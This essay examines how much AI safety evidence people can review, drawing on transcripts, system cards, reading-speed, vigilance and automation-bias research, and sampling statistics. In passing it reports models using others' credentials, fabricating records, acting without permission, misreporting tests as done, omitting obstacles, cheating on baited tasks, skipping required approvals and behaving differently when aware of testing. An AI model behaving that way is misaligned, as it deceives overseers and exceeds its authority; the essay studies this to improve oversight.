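# Human Review Capacity for AI Safety Evidence

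## The evidence, the reviewers and the decision they inform

In AI safety, human review capacity is the amount of evidence about an AI system that people can read and judge before someone decides whether the system is safe enough to use. Most of that evidence comes from tests. A developer such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind gives a new model thousands of tasks, keeps a written record of each attempt, and relies on those records when deciding whether to release the model.

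There are now far more records of AI models' work than people can read. Many models work as agents, which run in a loop, use tools such as a web browser or a command line, and choose their own next step. The record of one attempt at a task can therefore be as long as a book. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2025) had evaluated so many models and benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) that it judged it infeasible to check every record by hand for cheating. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, likewise call reading everything impractical once a dataset is large.

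### The documents

The raw evidence is the transcript, the full record of one run of an AI system, including the prompts, outputs, tool calls and, where available, the system's written reasoning. In *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, describes 6,390 transcripts from agents built on nine models that attempted 71 hacking exercises. Many of the transcripts were as long as a novel.

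A red-team log records attempts by people or other models to make a system misbehave, and the outcome of each attempt. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a setup in which "auditor" agents get a large budget of computing power, alter a task or its surroundings, watch how the model under test responds and adapt their next attempt. These agents have found models that used other people's credentials to finish a job, and models that fabricated replacement records without telling the user. The failed attempts in a log also matter because they show what the attackers thought of trying.

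The remaining documents are summaries and arguments. Developers publish a system card alongside a model to report its tests and their results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, has more than 200 pages and covers seven areas, including cybersecurity and the model's welfare. A risk report is a developer's written assessment of how likely its models are to cause serious harm, and it usually covers several models over a period. The section on sabotage in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) is organized as a series of numbered claims.

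A safety case is stricter in form. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and each step is supposed to be explicit enough for a critic to attack. Google DeepMind wrote one for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro on scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals that the developers did not intend. Google DeepMind argues that a model would need both the stealth of a top human and a working grasp of its own situation to cause severe harm by scheming, and that test results indicate Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), written by outside reviewers, raises many objections to the case but also calls it unusually explicit compared with most public justifications for releasing a model.

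### From transcript to decision

In these documents, transcripts are turned into scores, the scores support claims, and the claims combine into an argument that supports a decision to release the model or use it inside the company. These steps are needed because nobody could base a decision directly on transcripts as long as 6,390 novels. But each step loses information, sometimes including what a reviewer needed.

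The largest loss of information happens in scoring. A typical agent benchmark reduces a whole run to pass or fail. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, point out that a pass on a bug-fixing task may mean that the agent understood the bug, or that it copied the fix from the project's version history. An agent that makes a syntax error and an agent that deletes an entire branch of the code both score zero. In AISI's hacking exercises, one agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another triggered its provider's policy-violation detector in 30%. In a pass rate, both look like a lack of skill.

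The next step, from a score to a claim about what the model can do, leaves out the conditions of the test: which tools the agent had, how long it could run and what else was in its instructions. Kirgis and colleagues re-examined the logs of τ-Bench Airline, an airline customer-service benchmark, and found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had lowered one measure of reliability by nearly 50%. Errors can also inflate a score. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a project that runs many agents through many benchmarks, reports that an agent in one benchmark's official code included worked examples taken from the benchmark itself. The project found this by analysing logs after it had finished the evaluations, since the score alone did not reveal the problem, and dropped that agent from its results.

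When claims are combined into an argument, the information lost is mostly the margin by which each claim held. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an analysis of Anthropic's reasoning on the forum LessWrong, splits the total risk into types of misalignment, treats each as a product of probabilities, and traces most of the low values back to numbered claims. The claim it ranks as most important is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to act without being noticed. When Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November 2026, Anthropic presented its argument as a set of changes from the previous version. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the new system card, reports that covert capabilities had grown, but not enough to overturn the claim about them, that two other claims were weaker, and that five were unchanged. Mowshowitz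 accepts the conclusion for now but worries that a format built on small differences lets a developer dismiss each one in turn, long after the original argument has stopped being credible. That worry about the format seems right to me, whatever one thinks of this model.

Safety evidence informs a yes-or-no decision on whether to use or release a model. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and another before public release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The answer can be no, as when the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, it did so because the model was not always honest about which actions it had taken and went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. The link between a safety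 argument and a decision is often less clear. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case could not establish whether it had played any part in the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 or was only a research exercise.

### Who does the reviewing

Developers review most of their own evidence. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in its September system card in-house, and outside testers' findings informed the launch decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the outcome.

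Government institutes and non-profits are involved mainly at the stage of transcripts and scores, because they run their own tests. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that AISI and METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, both tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before release. METR also reviews arguments at a later stage. Anthropic published a trial version of its risk report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), together with an internal review and an independent one by METR.

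Regulators are the furthest removed from the transcripts. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both bear on how developers assess risk, and companies respond with documents such as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, no law yet requires developers to use outside evaluators, and system cards often give little detail on how the developer reached its results. The public can therefore question the reasoning in a card, but rarely the review of transcripts behind it.

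### What a review has to establish

Whoever does it, a review has to answer three questions: is the record complete, has someone read it correctly, and does the conclusion follow?

Gaps in safety evidence are easy to overlook. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an investigator needs after something goes wrong: logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system, and information about the tools it used. Public incident databases usually lack the agent's chain of thought (its written reasoning), since companies contribute voluntarily and the material is sensitive. Routine data cleaning also removes records. Dubois and colleagues filter out empty and incomplete runs before analysis, which is reasonable, though a run that crashed may be one where the agent did something odd. Other records are never created. According to one blogger's reading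 of Anthropic's second risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automated filter for dangerous content, that it had not noticed at the time. From the outside, a filter that isn't working looks the same as one with nothing to report, because neither raises alarms.

Reading a transcript correctly is hard even when the reviewer has all of it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong author peralice (2026) skimmed runs that an automated grader had marked as cheating and at first blamed the grader, because the model's account of its own work sounded honest. A closer look showed that the grader was right, because the model had misstated the numbers in its code in ways that changed what the solution did.

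A record can be complete and properly read and still not support the conclusion drawn from it. In its February risk report, Anthropic relied on a survey about use of the model in the section on AI speeding up AI research. METR reviewed that section, and its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states: "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Rereading the survey responses would not have resolved METR's objections, which concerned the sample size, the framing and coarseness of the questions, and earlier METR research on how poorly calibrated people's answers to such surveys are.

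### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, complicates every inference from tests to real use because it may change how the model behaves. The model may say in its output or reasoning that it is being tested, or the only trace of its recognition may be in its internal computations. Even a trivial detail can reveal the test. Dubois and colleagues mention a benchmark whose error messages exposed a file path containing the word "benchmark".

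It is becoming common for models to recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic had a judge model score transcripts of Mythos 5.2 for signs, drawn from the model's internals, that it believed it was being tested and that this belief affected a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the audit transcripts scored 6 or more out of 10, against 35% for Mythos 5.1. It also fairly criticises the system card for giving little estimate of how far, or in which direction, this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

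Other evidence on that point is mixed. In peralice's experiment, adding one sentence telling Fable 5.2 that it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour cut its rate of cheating on a baited task from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. The result fits the intuition that models behave better when they think someone is watching. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite at OpenAI, where all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Merely telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved its results substantially in opposite directions. So a reviewer cannot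 just adjust good test results downward by a standard amount. OpenAI adds that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the scores have some value for comparing models.

### An invented example

Language models read and write text in tokens, chunks that are often a short word and sometimes a piece of a longer one. In ordinary English, a token averages about three quarters of a word.

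Suppose a developer has 100,000 evaluation transcripts averaging 10,000 tokens, or about 7,500 words, for a total of a billion tokens, or about 750 million words. Suppose also that 1 in 1,000 contains a serious problem, such as an agent using a password it had no permission to use and leaving this out of its final message. Then 100 transcripts contain the problem and 99,900 do not. The share with the problem, here 0.1%, is called the prevalence. The developer does not know the prevalence in advance, and pass/fail scores will not reveal it, because an agent that uses a password without permission may well complete its task.

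The transcript length in the example is, if anything, modest. Dubois and colleagues allowed their agents up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, 250 times the average assumed here. The example's prevalence is closer to a guess. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, but the share of transcripts could be higher, because a completion is a single model response and one transcript can contain hundreds.

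## How much a person can read, and how reliably

### The hours

At an ordinary reading speed, one person would need about 28 years of full-time work to read the invented developer's 100,000 transcripts. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults read English non-fiction silently at an average of 238 words a minute. Most adults read between 175 and 300. Many textbooks give 300 as the normal rate, but much of the evidence for it came from short, easy passages, including one widely copied table that seems to describe ten undergraduates at MIT.

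At 250 words per minute (238 rounded up for simplicity), a 7,500-word transcript takes 30 minutes to read. Reading 100,000 of them takes 50,000 hours, or 27.8 person-years at 1,800 working hours a year. The fastest and slowest speeds in the normal range give 23 and 40 person-years. A single transcript of a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, takes 50 hours, which is more than a normal working week.

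These figures are probably too low, because a reviewer has to notice when something is wrong as well as follow the text. Some old reading tests come close to that task. In the Minnesota Speed of Reading test, students had to mark an awkward word near the end of each paragraph that spoiled its sense. According to Brysbaert, they read about 154 words a minute on this test in 1928 and 130 in 1978, compared with 309 on a similar test with very easy paragraphs. One psychologist of the period objected that the awkward words in the harder tests were too difficult to notice in normal reading, but a reviewer's job is to notice problems that are hard to spot.

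Readers can also go faster. The psychologist Ronald Carver proposed that people change speed to suit their purpose, reading 200 words a minute when learning for a test, 450 when skimming for ideas and 650 when scanning for particular words. The table applies several of these speeds to the invented example.

| Kind of reading | Words a minute | One transcript | Person-years for 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
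| Finding the wrong word in hard paragraphs (1978) | 130 | 58 minutes | 53 |
| Learning for a test (Carver) | 200 | 38 minutes | 35 |
| Ordinary non-fiction (Brysbaert) | 238 | 32 minutes | 29 |
| Skimming for ideas (Carver) | 450 | 17 minutes | 15 |
| Scanning for particular words (Carver) | 650 | 12 minutes | 11 |

The lower rows are less reliable than the upper ones. Brysbaert found no evidence for separate gears, except for a difference between reading and scanning. Carver's own experiments presented 100-word passages at rates from about 80 to 500 words a minute and tested what people had understood. Understanding fell as the rate rose, and the amount understood per minute peaked at about 300 words a minute. Above that rate, a reader covers more text but understands less in total in the same time. Finding particular words doesn't require a human reader, since a text search can do it in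 seconds.

Agent transcripts are also harder to read than non-fiction. Much of the text is code, file paths and error messages, and the reader has to remember what the agent changed two hundred steps ago to see why a command matters now. The agent's written reasoning may not help much. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that the reasoning text of Claude Mythos 5 was somewhat denser than that of earlier models and contained more jargon. However, agents repeat themselves, so reviewers can skip some of the text, such as a directory listing they have already read.

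### Real volumes

AISI's October 2025 case study covered 6,390 transcripts of a single type of task, hacking, and many were longer than 10,000 words. If 10,000 were the average, the set would contain about 64 million words, and one person reading 250 words a minute would need 4,260 hours, or 2.4 working years, to read it. The researchers read a selection, starting with failed attempts at ten of the exercises, and used software to look for patterns in the rest.

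The amount of reading also depends on how long a model's comments are. In AISI's data, three models wrote comments with a median length of nearly 1,000 characters, while the others had medians of 100 or less. Running the same tests on a new model can therefore produce ten times as much commentary to read.

Developers work at a larger scale. For the alignment assessment of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic generated "tens or hundreds of thousands" of test transcripts, and experts inspected "hundreds or thousands" of them by hand. That could be about 0.1% to 10% of the total, or more if they inspected several thousand out of only a few tens of thousands. The whole investigation drew on over a hundred hours of expert time. At an ordinary reading pace, the invented transcript would take half an hour, so a hundred hours is enough to read 200 of that length. If the experts inspected 1,000 and did nothing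 else, they had six minutes for each. "Over a hundred" could mean several hundred, and some test transcripts are short, but a good deal of this inspection must still have been skimming or partial reading.

Three months later, for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported tens of thousands of transcripts, expert review of hundreds and "many person-days" of expert time, so the numbers do not rise with every release. It also acknowledged that its automated audit had relatively thin coverage of tasks with very long trajectories, which are the ones people are least able to review themselves.

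System cards have grown too. Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026) counts six pages of assessment in the June 2024 card for Claude 3.5. A year later, the card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 had 122 pages, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). hugobowne's *Overview* records a 244-page card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The card for Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days later, has 232 pages, which plzai read in full for *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*. The card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, released in June, has 317 numbered pages. These last three cards total 793 pages in nine weeks, not counting the card for Opus 4.8, which came out in the same period.

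Much of the growth is in safety evidence. The alignment assessment took up 29 pages of the 2025 card and 119 pages of Anthropic's June 2026 card, nearly as many as the entire 2025 card.

One person can still read a card. The June card has about 580,000 characters, or very roughly 95,000 words, which takes just under seven hours to read at 238 words a minute. The September card for Mythos 5.1 is about a third shorter. But cards arrive often, and checking one takes far longer than seven hours. Even specialists now read selectively. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz remarks that at some point a long card forces the reader to skip things. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* covered mainly what had changed. In November, Mowshowitz tried to skip the parts of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 card that looked as expected. This is a sensible way to spend limited time, but a selective reader will tend to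 miss a problem in a section that looks the same as last time.

The cards also change after publication. OpenAI (2026) corrected health-benchmark figures in the card for GPT-6 Astra on September 22 and added an appendix on a new product a week later. Sixteen days after releasing its June card, Anthropic corrected the executive summary, which gave the alignment risk as "low" instead of the "very low" in the relevant section. The mistake was harmless and erred on the side of caution, but it affected one of the most important words in the document, on its most widely read page.

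### Rare problems

Everything so far assumes that a person who reads a transcript finds the problem in it. Psychologists have good reason to doubt this when problems are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for a tool in cluttered pictures, a task modelled on airport baggage screening. The volunteers missed about 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. The pictures were no harder when tools were rare, but the volunteers had learned to expect no tool.

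Learning to expect few targets is rational up to a point. If 99 pictures in 100 are empty, a quick "nothing there" is almost always right, so people stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report a target. Their overall accuracy can look excellent while their recall, the share of real targets they find, gets worse.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007) challenged part of this in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. When they let people correct their last answer, most of the extra misses disappeared. They argued that participants had often seen the target but pressed the wrong key out of habit. Wolfe's group later found that with harder pictures, people kept missing rare targets even when they could correct themselves. Nobody judges a transcript in a second by reflex, so transcript reviewers should avoid the misses that come from hasty key presses but still make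 those that come from giving up the search too early.

Breast screening is closer to the work of a safety reviewer. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into a hospital's normal workflow over several months, so that cancer remained rare among the images the radiologists saw. The radiologists had plenty of time and strong reasons to be careful, but they missed 30% of the added cancers. They missed 12% when they read the same images in a separate session where half the cases were positive.

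This result should carry over to transcripts in direction, though perhaps not in size. A radiologist knows what a tumour looks like, whereas a transcript reviewer may be looking for a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has described yet, which should make misses more common. On the other hand, an agent often states its plans in plain English, and a sentence such as "I will use the admin password I found" is easier to spot than a faint shadow. The invented example is also more extreme than either experiment. With 1 problem in 1,000 transcripts and 30 minutes for each, a reader would find one about every 500 hours, or roughly three months of full-time work. Anyone would find it hard to keep searching carefully for that long between problems.

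As a partial remedy, airport software inserts images of fictional weapons among the scans of real bags so that screeners keep finding things. A developer could plant known problems among its transcripts in the same way.

### Fatigue and speed

Reviewers also get worse as a session goes on. The classic evidence is Norman Mackworth's wartime research for the Royal Air Force, *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). Radar operators on long watches were missing submarines, so Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial in small, regular steps and report the rare occasions when it jumped a double step. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each later half hour of a two-hour watch.

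A person reading a transcript controls the pace, can take breaks, and has something like a story to follow. Mackworth's volunteers had none of these, so a transcript reader's attention should decline more slowly than theirs did. But long stretches of tool output are monotonous, and the reader is also waiting for something that almost never happens, which is what made watching the clock so hard.

Code review provides the most direct evidence on reading speed, and the material is similar because agents spend much of their time writing code. Jason Cohen's *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (2006) describes about 2,500 reviews by 50 developers at Cisco, covering 3.2 million lines over ten months. Reviewers found the most defects per line when they read no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time. In 87% of reviews faster than about 450 lines an hour, they found fewer defects per line than average.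 They also became less effective after about an hour of continuous work.

The study has important weaknesses. Cohen's company sold code-review software. The developers were not randomly assigned review speeds, and people may review code faster when it has few defects. Nobody knew how many defects the code contained, so the study measured defects found rather than recall. Even so, the pattern matches the results from Carver's passages and the mammograms, and the advice to review small pieces in short sessions is easy to follow.

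Taken at face value, the Cisco speeds greatly increase the estimated workload. If a line of code averages 10 tokens, a careful reviewer working at 400 lines an hour reads 4,000 tokens of code an hour, compared with 20,000 tokens of ordinary prose. If only a quarter of each invented transcript were code that needed this much care, the code would take about 37 minutes and the rest about 23. The time per transcript would double to an hour, and the total would rise from 28 person-years to about 56.

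### Leaning on the machine

No developer will pay for 56 person-years of reading, so software usually chooses what people see. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic combined its experts' reading with extensive model-assisted review. This makes the workload manageable but exposes reviewers to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it.

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, put students in a simple flight simulator, some with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event that the instruments plainly showed, students with the aid missed about 40% of such events, while those without it missed about 3%. When the aid recommended an action that the instruments contradicted, most students followed the aid. The equivalent errors in transcript review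 are treating unflagged transcripts as clean, and agreeing with a flag or a verdict of "no problem" without reading the passage it refers to.

Experience protects only partly against the second error. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right about 20% of the time and the very experienced about 45%. The researchers had planted the wrong suggestions, but a radiologist who had worked with the tool for months might have learned when to distrust it.

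People who know the weaknesses of language models can still be misled by them. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors trained in the use of AI worked through written cases and could consult advice from a language model. One group received advice with deliberate errors in half the cases and scored about 73% on diagnostic reasoning, against about 85% for the group whose advice contained no planted errors. The trial was small, with 44 doctors and six cases. Of the experiments here, it most resembles a safety reviewer reading a model's fluent summary, because in both situations the advice comes with reasons that sound good.

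In transcript review, the agent under test has written part of the evidence, including a closing message on what it did, and none of these experiments covers this problem. Anthropic gives examples from Mythos 5's work inside the company in which the model said its work was tested end to end when it was not, and reported a software release as healthy without checking enough to know. OpenAI found that its GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work (quoted in Mowshowitz). A tired reviewer will be tempted to read the closing message first and use it as a guide to the rest. The LessWrong author peralice made roughly this mistake on first reading some cheating runs, and blamed the grader.

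### When two people read the same transcript

If two careful readers disagree about whether a transcript shows a problem, then recall is not even well defined, because it depends on whose judgement counts. Researchers usually report agreement with a statistic called kappa, which removes the agreement that would arise by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much reviewers agree, corrected for the agreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The correction matters most when problems are rare. If two reviewers each flag 1 transcript in 1,000 at random, they will agree on about 99.8% of transcripts because both leave almost everything unflagged, but their kappa will be about zero.

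*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli et al., 2022), from Anthropic, measured how closely people agreed when rating red-team transcripts. Crowd workers made nearly 39,000 attempts to get harmful answers out of chatbots and rated the success of their own attempts on a five-point scale. Three other people also rated a sample of the transcripts. Kappa among those three was about 0.49, which is usually considered moderate agreement, and it fell to 0.32 when the original attacker was included. Attackers know what they were after, so they may count as a success something that a stranger reads as a bland answer, or the reverse.

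Some disagreement comes from differences in raters' backgrounds. Aroyo and colleagues (2023) built the DICES dataset to study this, and part of it has more than 100 raters for each conversation. They found that judgements of what is unsafe varied systematically with characteristics such as age, gender and ethnicity. Averaging the ratings would hide that variation, and adding more raters from the same group would not reveal it. The finding applies well to red-team logs about offensive or harmful speech. It probably matters less for an agent that deleted a database, where most people would agree that something went wrong and might disagree only about how serious it was.

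Much of the remaining disagreement comes from vague questions. AISI says one limitation of its case study was a looser protocol than it would have liked, and it discusses what should count as an "issue" in a transcript. One definition is anything that affects what the evaluator can claim about a model's abilities. Another is a failure that would disappear with slightly more effort to get the model to perform. A broken tool that no extra effort with the model could fix would count under the first definition but not the second, so two reviewers could disagree about it without either making a mistake.

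Narrower questions help make judgments more reliable. *SAFESEARCH* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI search agents repeat bad advice from an unreliable website. Each of its 300 test cases has a checklist describing the specific harm the website was meant to cause. A language model used the checklist to give a yes-or-no verdict, and the paper reports over 95% agreement in a human study that validated this method. That is a raw percentage rather than a kappa, so it is not comparable with the red-team figures, and the study's purpose was to check an automated judge. Still, the design shows why narrow questions help, since a checklist can settle whether an answer recommends a particular fake product. It doesn't help with harms its author did not foresee, which are often the ones a human reader is there to catch.

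### What the reading finds

These quantities fit together in a simple formula:

problems found = transcripts read × prevalence × recall

If the hypothetical developer had one person read all 100,000 transcripts, with a prevalence of 0.1% and the 70% recall of the radiologists in their normal workflow, that reader would find 70 of the 100 problems after 28 years. In 100 hours, or two and a half weeks of work, the reader would get through 200 transcripts and could expect to find 0.14 problems, so the most likely result is finding none. The 70% figure comes from another profession and may well be too high at such low prevalence.

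Having a second person read the same transcripts raises recall, but that person would find more additional problems by reading new ones. If both readers have 70% recall and miss problems independently, together they catch 91% of the problems in the transcripts they share. The second reader adds 21 percentage points, but in the same time could have caught 70% of the problems in new transcripts. Real readers tend to miss the same hard cases, so the gain from a second reading would be even smaller. A second reading makes most sense when the verdict on a particular transcript matters a great deal.

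Reading speed is a harder choice because recall depends on it. A reader who spends 12 minutes on each transcript instead of 30 covers 500 in the same 100 hours, and finds more problems in total as long as recall stays above 28%. It probably would for problems that are visible to someone skimming, such as an agent wiping a directory or announcing that it is going to cheat. The invented agent that uses a password without permission and leaves this out of its final message is harder to catch by skimming. The reader has to notice one command among hundreds, remember that nobody authorised it, and see that the final message, which looks like an ordinary summary of a completed task, doesn't mention it.

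## What reading a sample can establish

Someone who reads 200 of the invented developer's 100,000 transcripts will probably find nothing wrong. If the 200 were picked at random, finding nothing still limits how common the problem can be in the rest.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a share p of all transcripts contain the problem, and that the reader never misses one. The chance that a randomly chosen transcript is clean is 1 − p, and the chance that n of them are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The more common the problem, the less likely a clean sample becomes. By convention, statisticians look for the value of p at which a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

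(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a random sample of n items contains no problems, the 95% upper bound on their prevalence is about 3/n, because a higher prevalence would produce at least one problem in the sample more than 95% of the time. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" for doctors in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from an injured blood vessel. The upper bound on the true rate was as high as 12 in 100 for some small series, and 4 in 1,000 for the largest.

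Reading 300 transcripts takes the invented developer 150 hours. If all of them are clean, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that at most 1% of the full set is bad, which could still mean 1,000 bad transcripts. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 clean transcripts and 1,500 hours, or about ten months of one person's work. The full set could then still contain 100 bad transcripts, the number the example started with.

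The bound is a worst case, not an estimate. In the example, where the true prevalence is 0.1%, a sample of 300 comes out clean 74% of the time. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) warns that cautious upper bounds can backfire when used in later calculations. A developer who entered 1% for a model with 300 clean transcripts and 0.1% for one with 3,000 would be ranking the models by how many transcripts reviewers had read.

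Real readers also miss things, which loosens the bound. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, worked out how many clean transcripts would rule out a 5% rate of flaws in a benchmark. Their answer was about 75 if people catch 80% of flaws, and about 120 for a scanner that catches half. A perfect reader would need 60. These figures fit a simple correction, which is to divide by recall:

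p ≈ 3/(n × recall)

If reviewers have 70% recall, as the radiologists did in their normal workflow, 300 clean transcripts put the upper bound on prevalence at 1.4% rather than 1%. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 430 clean transcripts, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 4,300, which is more than a year of reading.

### Ten runs of the same task

The rule of three assumes that each transcript is independent evidence. Evaluators often run the same task several times, and those runs resemble one another because they share instructions, files and opportunities to misbehave. If a task offers no password to steal, ten clean runs provide little more evidence than one.

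The usual correction turns n runs into a smaller effective sample size:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of runs per task, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between runs of the same task. It is 0 when runs of the same task are no more alike than runs of different tasks, and 1 when every run of a task ends the same way. For 100 tasks run 10 times each, with ρ = 0.5, the 1,000 transcripts are equivalent to 1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 182 independent ones. More runs per task would add little, because a task can never count for more than 1/ρ independent runs. With ρ = 0.5, that limit is two runs per task, or 200 in all.

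Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 16 models 99 programming problems and ran each problem five times. The median correlation ρ was 0.744, and models passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of problems. Treating the runs as independent made the margins of error for performance on new problems about half as wide as they should have been. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran questions from GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use, 64 times each and found correlations from 0.304 to 0.774.

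Those figures are for getting the right answer, and the correlation may be lower for harmful actions. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, ran agents on simulated office systems and compared the database before and after each run to find any damage. In one task, the agent was supposed to wait for a committee's approval before making a change. Every model family in the study sometimes went ahead anyway, but none did so every time. The table shows how much evidence 100 tasks run 10 times each would provide at some of these correlations.

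| Outcome | ρ | Effective sample size of 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Damage by agents, models used in development (Khurdi) | 0.124 | 473 |
| Damage by agents, models tested later (Khurdi) | 0.212 | 344 |
| Correct answers, GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions (Mustahsan and colleagues) | 0.304 | 268 |
| Invented example | 0.5 | 182 |
| Correct programs, median model (Zhou and colleagues) | 0.744 | 130 |

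A reader with limited time who wants to estimate an overall rate should usually prefer new tasks to repeated ones. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with 400 runs, where differences between tasks matter about five times as much as the luck of a single run. Spreading the runs over 100 tasks gives a margin of error 68% smaller than concentrating them on 10. But finding out whether one particular dangerous task can go wrong requires repeated runs. Khurdi found 13 combinations of model and task in the development runs that produced damage at least once, and on average a single run of these was clean 80% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 skipped the committee's approval in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, an auditor would need 18 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once.

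Putting the effective sample size into the rule of three gives only a rough guide. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), Bandana Kaur of APIsec Research Labs, part of a security firm, points out that the exact bound for a clean sample requires a whole number of independent trials, which 181.8 is not. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each task has its own failure rate. If all 1,000 runs in the invented example were clean, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.3% if the runs were counted as independent, 1.65% using the effective sample size, and about 1.0% using the beta-binomial model.

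Published results often leave out the numbers needed for such estimates. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 test prompts drew a response more harmful than a standard refusal. As Kaur notes, the company sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. Users receive individual responses, but people outside the company can't work out what share of the responses were harmful.

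### Choosing what to read

Random reading wastes most of a reviewer's time when problems are rare, so Dubois and colleagues suggest also choosing some transcripts deliberately. Reviewers can read failures as well as successes, runs that barely passed or barely failed, and runs that hit an error or ran out of tokens. A success in suspiciously few steps is also worth reading, because the agent may have found an unintended shortcut.

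This kind of reading finds rare problems that leave some trace in the records, such as a very short run. In the invented example, suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 transcripts are suspiciously short successes, and 80 of the 100 problems are among them. A reader can expect to find eight problems in 200 transcripts drawn at random from the short successes, compared with 0.2 in 200 drawn at random from the full set.

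Those eight problems in 200 transcripts establish only that the developer has at least eight bad transcripts. They do not mean that 4% of all its transcripts are bad, because the reader picked the worst group. The other 98,000 transcripts had no chance of selection, so the reading gives no information about them. A statement that experts read several hundred transcripts by hand is therefore hard to interpret unless it also explains how they chose them.

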